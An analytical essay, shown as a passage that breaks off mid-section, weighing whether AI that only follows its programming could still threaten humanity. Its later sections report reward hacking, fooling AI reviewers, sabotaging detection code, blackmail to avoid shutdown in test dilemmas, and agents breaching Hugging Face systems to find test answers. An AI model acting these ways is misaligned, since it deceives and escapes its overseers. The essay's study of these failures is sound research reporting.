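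Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The thesis is much more plausible with this definition than it would be if intelligence included wisdom. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and it may be, but the man could still be very good at planning so that his pains fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could lack whatever it takes to understand them and still plan superbly.

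He allows some exceptions. A very simple system cannot have complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception implies that a highly intelligent machine must be kind.

Pinker's argument about motives starts from almost the same premise. Bostrom adds that if an intelligent system can lack a wish to dominate, it can also lack any concern for people.

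*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values cannot be as independent as this view assumes, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. This may be a good account of animals, but Bostrom would answer that an AI did not evolve and could be less like a human being than an alien would be, since an alien would at least have needed food and safety. Even if intelligence always comes with values, the paper would still have to show that a machine's values would include human survival, since the values of many evolved creatures do not.

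A more serious weakness is that showing a hostile AI is possible does not show that one is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of defending the modest claim that a hostile AI could exist, then reasoning as if they had shown that one probably will. Bostrom is careful to limit his thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible, and he notes that it does not cover how easily anyone could give a machine a chosen goal. But the accusation does apply to anyone who cites the thesis as evidence that AI will be hostile. The thesis removes one reason for feeling safe, but a case for expecting hostile AI needs other evidence, such as how often real designers and real training produce the wrong goal.

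### Why the premises leave out consciousness, malice and free will

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the whole case in five steps, which in outline are these:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to adopt some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation.
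3. AI may come to surpass human intelligence quickly, by improving itself.
4. When people notice that an AI is not doing what they intended and try to correct it, it is likely to resist.
5. An AI far more intelligent than people would be able to defeat their attempts to regain control.

Any of these claims could be false, and the last four are bold predictions. But none of them involves the machine feeling anything, hating anyone or choosing freely.

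Russell uses a thought experiment to explain why consciousness isn't also required. Suppose someone gives you a program and asks whether it threatens humanity. You study the code and find that, when run, it will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Then you learn that running the code also makes the machine conscious. This doesn't change your prediction, because you based it on the code. Russell concludes that what matters is "competence, not consciousness".

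Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest current version of the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly because they assume so little about minds. In a supplement to the book, *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, whether or not it works like a brain. They argue that an AI that invented new technology and spread its infrastructure across the planet could kill everyone as a side effect, and that it would then hardly matter whether the AI had experiences. Their best guess is that today's AI is probably not conscious, though they say they become less sure every year, and that a superintelligence would not need to be. They say their argument does not depend on this guess.

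Someone could object that a machine without experiences could never plan or understand well enough to be dangerous. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds that a human arm needs blood to work, but a robot arm does not. This comparison shows only that consciousness might be unnecessary, and nobody understands consciousness well enough to be certain. But people can test how capable a machine is without settling whether it has experiences. If planning does require consciousness, then a machine that plans well is conscious, and the argument that it could be dangerous still holds.

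This view doesn't require malice because an indifferent AI could kill people just as well, as happens in the *AI 2027* story. Yudkowsky included this point when he listed the premises of the case and challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which he rejected. Caplan (2016), a sceptic about the danger, agreed at once with the part of another premise that said AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of that premise too full of jargon to judge. Anyone who argues from that point to extinction must still show that the machine would have both a reason to kill people and the power to do it.

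Russell describes a bacterium that swims for longer when it senses more glucose and tumbles about when it senses less. Evolution built this behaviour into its genes, but Russell does not think that rules out intelligence, because evolution also built the basic design of the human brain. Evolution could not build in the location of the glucose, so it built in a way of finding it. A built-in mechanism can therefore produce actions that depend on circumstances its maker never foresaw, and it does not need free will to do so.

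### Whether the argument uses two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the case fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reduces the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that together they do not prove anything. The first concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, in a much greater amount. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

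They then try each meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If it means general intelligence in both, the orthogonality thesis looks false. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes they change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand might think it over and stop. A machine that surpassed people in almost every mental ability should also be able to reconsider its goals.

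If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, the claim about losing control is doubtful. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take into account its power supply, its opponent's weaknesses and the people who might turn it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem as the battle changes and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. They imagine an improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but can never think that some things are more important than winning. They see no reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

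Defenders of the argument from programming cannot use this objection. Müller and Cannon expect humanity to be safe from a superintelligent machine with a badly stated goal because the machine could examine the goal and reject it. That would require autonomous thought, which these defenders say machines can never have.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would use its present goal to judge whether another would be better. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considered switching to protecting ecosystems, it would compare how many paperclips each choice would lead to. Keeping its present goal would nearly always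 lead to more.

He deals with the improved Go program in a similar way. It could consider the thought that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, but whether it would believe this depends on what "bad" means to it. If "bad" means winning fewer games of Go, the thought is false, and a more intelligent machine is less likely to believe false things.

An AI sometimes has reason to change its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI captures a machine built to maximize paperclips and offers it a permanent heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it switches its goal to protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the stronger AI will destroy every paperclip within reach. The machine switches because that leads to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that such cases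 refute only a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost every pairing of intelligence and goal is stable in every environment. They do not refute a weaker version, which says that each pairing is stable in some environment.

Häggström's reply works well for a machine with a single, definite goal. He admits that it is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such a goal can stay stable in a highly intelligent mind, which is part of what Müller and Cannon doubt. The human case supports their doubt, since people do revise their deepest goals. Häggström's explanation is that people don't know clearly what their goals are, so they try out different ones. But a trained model may be in the same position, with many half-formed tendencies and no definite goal to preserve. Its goals might well change as it became more capable, which Häggström's reply doesn't rule out, but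 Müller and Cannon don't show that they would change for the better.

That would require three contested philosophical claims to be true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and is sceptical of it but does not rule it out. Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favoured keeping them alive. If it required maximising pleasure, a machine might do better to turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not endorse that view.

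So Müller and Cannon are right that the argument assumes a machine could understand the world well enough to take control of it without coming to question its goal, but their objection does not show that this assumption is false. They also think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Agreeing that a machine only follows its program

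People who hold this view can accept much of premise 1. Soares completely accepts its first sense, that an AI runs on instructions. He calls the idea of an AI "breaking free" of its source code confused, because the system is its source code. Even a program that rewrites itself does so because the original code led it to. Russell accepts the third sense, that the objectives come from people. The broom and the bottle factory do harm even though they run entirely on instructions and have only the goals that people gave them.

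The second sense, in which people specified the machine's behaviour in advance, is harder to concede. If designers had listed everything a machine would do, they could read the list and remove whatever was dangerous. The view therefore depends on some behaviour being unspecified, though not much. A machine could find a harmful way to reach a harmless goal even if it had no more freedom than a chess program has to choose its moves, and Samuel accepted that his checkers program had that freedom.

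The dispute is then mostly about premise 3, that nothing without autonomous or creative thought can threaten humanity with extinction. Wiener's war machine is a counterexample if such a machine could be capable enough and have access to enough weapons. A sceptic can deny that either condition will be met, or argue that designers would state the goal properly or notice the error in time. LeCun and Newport make some of these arguments.

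## The view that the danger lies in people and in what machines are connected to

Wiener's war machine had to find its own policy by playing war games, but a third group of writers thinks a machine could contribute to a catastrophe without doing so. It could do exactly the job people gave it, with no goal of its own, and the harm would come from what they had connected it to or asked it to do. These writers agree with Hiltzik that people are behind everything a machine does, but they do not find this reassuring.

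The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, locates the risk in the interaction between capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure they work through. It uses a standard formula from national security:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat covers the people who might do harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in equipment and institutions, and consequence is the harm that follows. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these three factors, but they show why a machine without intentions can still increase the risk. It can give a malicious person new abilities, add a weak point to a sound system, or leave people less time to correct a mistake.

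### Warning systems and weapons

The computers used to detect nuclear attacks during the Cold War had no more will than a thermostat, but they still gave false warnings of attack.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a huge Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack, meant for testing NORAD's computers, had somehow got into the live warning display. The display correctly showed the simulated data it received. Eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, the Archive adds, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers cancelled the alert because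 neither the radars nor the launch-detecting satellites showed any sign of an attack.

The alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the alarms to a faulty 46-cent chip that changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews went to their planes and started the engines.

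Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and command posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm returned on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and the crews started their engines again. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that engineers had changed the program after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not do so immediately on 6 June. Samuel had made an exception for the "infrequent case of malfunctioning", but this component had malfunctioned three times in two weeks, counting a six-second alarm in May.

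One warning nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the time that day's alarm began.

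Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms brought the country close to nuclear war. Starting the engines only made it easier for the bombers to escape an attack on their bases, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before anyone used a weapon. They concluded that the electronic part of the system had failed but the human part had worked. Brown likewise told Carter to expect more false alerts but to trust the "human safeguards". But Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these incidents, argued that the same alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis.

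The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. In a bunker outside Moscow, the satellite warning system showed one missile launched from the United States, then four more. The usual explanation is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flare of rocket engines. RFE/RL notes that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, but he judged this one false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. The National Park Service, which runs a museum at a former US missile site, says his decision is credited with preventing a mistaken nuclear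 attack.

People made the right decision in all four of these alarms, which is good evidence that human judgement helps but weak evidence that it is reliable enough. If officers had a one in five chance of getting each alarm wrong, they would still get all four right about 41% of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). Their success also depended on having a few minutes to check the warning against something else, such as a radar that worked separately from the faulty computer.

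In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that left much less to human judgement. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. Perimeter would check for signs such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If it found them, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive calls the system "semi-automatic" and says that it may have been in operation as late as the early 1990s, though its history can't be settled without Russian records.

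Such a machine can be very simple. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the example of the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which consists of bombs and a tape listing the circumstances in which to explode them. It does not need to plan or understand anything. Richards and colleagues think a flawed AI system that controls nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, and that a stupid system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one.

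This example directly challenges premise 3 of the argument from programming, that nothing without autonomous or creative thought can threaten humanity with extinction. A defender could reply that the threat comes from the bombs and from whoever connected them to the machine. That is true, but the combination of machine and bombs is just as dangerous. The example shows that a machine without thought can contribute to a catastrophe. That catastrophe could be extinction only if a nuclear war could kill everyone, and Richards and colleagues do not claim that it would.

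Richards and colleagues expect wide agreement that autonomous AI systems should stay out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. But keeping a person in that chain does not guarantee that the person has much control. The officers in Perimeter's bunker, for example, would have had far less information than the American officers had in 1980.

### People who want to do harm

An AI system that follows every instruction will also follow a murderer's, unless its developers prevent this. The goal then comes entirely from a person, so misuse remains possible even if premise 1 is true and AI does only what people programmed it to do. The practical question is how much the system adds to what that person could have done without it.

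Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Staff gave no technical instruction, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

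Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. The models did seem to help people make partial progress, since the AI group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

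The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But a trained biologist might benefit much more from a model than a beginner who cannot tell when its answer is wrong.

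Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, even for mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that the models of that time were no substitute for laboratory skill, even though they answered biology questions well. Those models are now well over a year old, so the trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

The argument from programming applies differently to known and new weapons. A machine could help someone copy a known weapon without producing any new ideas, because other people already have the necessary knowledge. Helping with a new weapon might require some of the creativity that premise 2 denies to machines, although a person could supply the idea and use the machine for the routine work.

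Most people who worry about misuse predict something less than extinction. Richards and colleagues call massive death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility". The Federation of American Scientists associates the risk of more people gaining dangerous abilities with the view that AI is a powerful but manageable technology. It mentions "potentially existential consequences" when describing a different view, in which AI systems become far more powerful than humans. Extinction through misuse would require a weapon that could reach everyone, and someone who either wanted extinction or lost control of something they had released.

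### Why some of them reject the rogue-AI scenario

Richards and colleagues take misuse and badly designed weapons seriously but consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. They write that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment, and they argue that AI does none of these to people today. It cannot physically hunt anyone, people control its effect on the climate, and it depends on people for electricity, chips and buildings. In their view, a superintelligent machine would presumably recognise that it needed people and try to keep them alive.

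For this to change, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, chip-making, construction, the running of power stations and the logistics that connect them. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software. They describe each major step as a checkpoint at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Giving AI control of weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint, and they think people should raise the alarm then whether or not the AI is superintelligent.

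The argument from dependence is strongest against a sudden attack by a machine that plans ahead. Dependence gives such a machine a reason to wait, but no reason to spare people once it no longer needs them. It also offers no protection against a machine too simple to take it into account. The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, needed people to maintain it and would have killed them anyway. Richards and colleagues can accept this, since they consider flawed systems the more likely danger. Their confidence about the long run therefore rests mainly on the checkpoints, which help only if people are willing to stop at them.

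### Systems that do their jobs while people lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to think people might not stop. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, protest and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has applied in every known society.

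In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. Wages would dwindle, and companies would have much less reason to produce things for ordinary people.

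Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI companies to states funded by oil, which have less need to listen to their citizens. Even a dictator today needs human police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and automated forces would weaken that protection. Similarly, a set of ideas that destroyed its followers has usually disappeared with them, but ideas that AI systems spread among themselves could survive without human followers.

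Losses in one area make the others harder to defend. People who had lost their wages might ask the government to support them by taxing AI companies, but they would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. The companies could also use their new wealth to lobby against the tax.

This could happen even if every machine did what its owner asked. One AI system might cut a company's costs, another might collect taxes efficiently and a third might keep readers on a news site, while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. Premise 1 could be true of every system involved. The scenario does not require autonomous *thought* either, although it does require machines that can operate without much supervision.

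Kulveit and colleagues say that this "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes". AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford to live. But their paper is mostly about a permanent loss of human influence, which they also count as an existential catastrophe even though people could survive it. They quote a bolder forecast from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 he put the chance of extinction through gradual loss of control at 50%, a personal judgement rather than a calculated result, and thought the last humans would most likely die between 2040 and 2050.

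*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a gentler version in which AI acts in people's best interests and makes better decisions than they do. People hand over one choice after another, lose the skill of choosing, and end up like adults under the care of a legal guardian. Krook calls this an existential risk because he thinks nothing could compensate for the loss of autonomy. It is not extinction, since everyone may still be alive.

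The main objection is that the mechanism does not explain how *everyone* loses power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages. But some people would still own the companies, machines and land, and would receive the income from them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The few people running the leading countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were going to lose power, and strong reasons to prevent it. On this account, a small group would probably gain extreme power. For that group to lose power too, the AI systems would probably have to be misaligned, which makes the scenario much more like the rogue-AI one. The notes estimate that everyone losing power without misalignment is roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a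 catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that owning capital may not protect anyone during very fast growth, since English landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners lost power to other people, and they did not starve. The objection therefore makes extinction by this route much less convincing, because even a tiny ruling group would consist of living humans, but it does little to weaken the warning that ordinary people could lose influence.

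Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would decline so far without resisting. He objects that in this kind of scenario every feedback makes matters worse, as if people would never organise, change their minds or reject a technology. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it. Jedlička thinks conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the process, and that fear of advanced AI might cause serious upheaval before such AI exists. His criticism makes an unopposed decline seem less likely, but a society fighting over AI would not necessarily be safer, especially if both sides had automated weapons.

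## Whether today's systems do only what people specified

The argument from programming assumes that AI does only what people programmed it to do. If "programmed" means that people specified the behaviour in advance, this is a factual claim, and evidence about existing systems can count against it. Researchers have found two kinds of behaviour that could contradict it. In the first, people specify a score, and training finds behaviour that earns the score but that nobody had in mind. In the second, a trained system does something that nobody asked for and no score rewarded, which is much harder to reconcile with the assumption.

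### The boat that never finished its race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward.

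The trained boat went to a lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

Some invented numbers show why circling was better than finishing. Suppose that a target is worth 10 points, that the full course has 25 targets, and that a run lasts 100 seconds, just long enough to finish. Suppose also that one turn around the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets. Then:

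$$\text{finishing} = 25 \times 10 = 250 \text{ points}$$

$$\text{circling} = \frac{100}{10} \times 3 \times 10 = 300 \text{ points}$$

Crossing the finish line adds nothing to the score. The boat learns by trial and error, as the trained thermostat did. Eventually it drifts into the lagoon and picks up points by turning, so it learns to turn more often and at better times. The program never checks whether the boat is winning, because nobody gave it that aim.

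An obvious fix is to add a bonus for finishing. With these numbers, any bonus above 50 points would make finishing score higher than circling. But if a run could last 200 seconds and crossing the finish line ended it, circling would earn 600 points, and the bonus would have to be more than 350. To set a large enough bonus, the designers would have to work out in advance how much every alternative could earn, including ones they had not thought of.

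Google DeepMind (2020) offers a more general diagnosis. The points for targets were a shaping reward, which developers give along the way to make a goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that every position has a value, written $\Phi$, and a move earns the difference between two values (leaving out a small correction for rewards that come later):

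$$\text{extra reward} = \Phi(\text{new position}) - \Phi(\text{old position})$$

If $\Phi$ measures how far along the course the boat is, the boat gains points by going forward and loses the same number by going back. Circling in the lagoon and ending where it began earns the boat zero, which removes the incentive to stay there.

People specified the boat's score and discovered by watching that the boat would circle. A defender of premise 1 could fairly say that the boat did precisely what people specified, since they asked for points and got points. But on that reading, the premise doesn't imply that people can read the specification to find out what a system will do, as they could if it were a list of permitted actions.

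The repair also requires a way to measure what people want, and the honesty of an answer is harder to measure than a boat's position. OpenAI suggested adding human feedback, and thought a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. That seems plausible for a boat on fire, since anyone watching can see something is wrong.

The remedy is less plausible when the work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that sometimes convince reviewers they have accomplished something when they have not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer, another AI, had been told to look for that kind of cheating. These are one organisation's observations, not a measured rate, but they show how reward hacking could survive the remedy. If a reviewer gives a high score to a convincing write-up, training makes convincing write-ups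 more likely, whether or not the work behind them is good.

### Training that spreads beyond its subject

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model behaved in ways it had not been trained to. They took GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

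The researchers also trained two comparison models, and neither showed the effect. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same kind of flawed code, but the user in each example had asked for it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone did not cause the change, and it mattered that the reply deceived someone. One plausible explanation is that a model learns from text by many kinds of people and characters, and training it to give users flawed code without telling them makes it more likely to answer other questions as a malicious character would.

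Other researchers have reproduced the effect with very different material. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports each had a similar result in three families of models from other companies. It also distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to grant a request it would normally refuse. A model with emergent misalignment may still refuse a directly harmful request, even though its answers to open questions about power or society get worse.

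Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the change is broad but uneven. They could partly predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity on that question before the training. The pattern is therefore not random, and developers may learn to forecast it, but they would need to do so only because they did not specify the result.

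A team at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could spread in the same way. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then used rewards to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible. As expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to getting a high score. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded sabotage.

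The usual safety training on ordinary conversations made this model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped spreading to other behaviour. The computer-security class in Betley's experiment had a similar effect. In both cases the model still learned the narrow behaviour, but the surrounding words determined what else it learned.

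Both teams deliberately created conditions that might produce misbehavior. One supplied deceptive examples, and the other supplied descriptions of cheating and tasks that rewarded it. Even so, Betley's model gave acceptable answers most of the time. We can therefore infer little from these experiments about how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. But they are evidence against premise 1, that AI does *only* what people programmed, because the trained systems did things that nobody wrote, requested or rewarded.

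A defender could answer that the behaviour must have come from people, perhaps through the stories about evil machines in the text the models learned from. This may well be right, but an author who wrote about a murderous robot in 1950 did not specify how a chatbot would answer a question in 2025. The second sense of "programmed" is about whether anyone chose the behaviour, which is a separate matter from where it came from.

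### How far people can shape behaviour

If training often had such results, chatbots would be unusable, and they aren't. Even Hubinger, whose warning about extinction Hiltzik was answering, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed "pretty well aligned", though he worried about future ones. A defender of premise 1 can also cite direct evidence that developers can change a model's behaviour in the direction they want.

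The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, the model acts as an agent with a goal and has a chance to reach it unethically, for example by blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

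| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI not taking the bait in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 3% |
| Almost three times as much of this material | About 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising users on *their* ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Researchers first trained a model that sometimes gave in to temptation on thousands of examples of resisting it. This helped surprisingly little, but examples that explained the decision worked much better. Conversations in which an AI gave advice worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in them faced no temptation itself.

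The advice also carried over better to other situations. When Kutasov and colleagues ran broader automated audits, they found that training on dilemmas like those in the test had not reduced misbehaviour in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had received such training, and its blackmail rate was near zero. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed that it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

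They also investigated why the original model misbehaved. Their best explanation is that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and did not carry over well enough when the model worked as an agent. On this account, the model fell back on what it had learned from text, where a dilemma like this resembles the start of a dramatic story about an AI. In one test, misbehaviour was much more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, documents about the behaviour Anthropic wanted, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

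These results support premise 1 in one respect. People wrote down how they wanted the model to behave and got it much closer to that behavior. But they did this by trying many methods and measuring each one, and they say they don't fully understand why several of them work. A developer who retrains a model has to test it to find out what changed, and may test for the wrong thing.

It is also unclear how far the methods carry over to other developers' models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a negative result from a similar idea. Its researchers trained a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through its development. The misaligned documents made the model worse in closely related settings, but that effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made no substantial difference.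 The two results do not contradict each other, because the documents, models and training all differed from Anthropic's, but they suggest that nobody yet has a method that works wherever developers apply it.

More recent work has had encouraging results on specific faults. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude itself ran training experiments on ten kinds of failure, such as privacy violations, one at a time. For each, it found changes that improved scores on the chosen tests without making the models less capable. The blackmail example is a reason for caution, since a better score on a chosen test may come with little improvement elsewhere.

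Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December, seven months after Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less to read when they want to know why it did something.

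Developers therefore have a great deal of influence over their systems, and it may grow. But they do not have the kind of specification that premise 1 needs, one that settles what a system will do before anybody tests it. The premise, in its second sense, is false of today's trained models.

### The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test set by OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. People mostly agree on the facts but disagree sharply about what they mean. Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer, describes two extreme views. One is that the episode was the first outbreak of a machine civilisation. The other is that it was an ordinary security failure by a company that had set up an irresponsible test.

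The people nearer the second extreme have plenty of evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI confirmed it had lowered the safeguards on purpose. Axios' later article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. An internal team had noticed agents going online without permission a month earlier.

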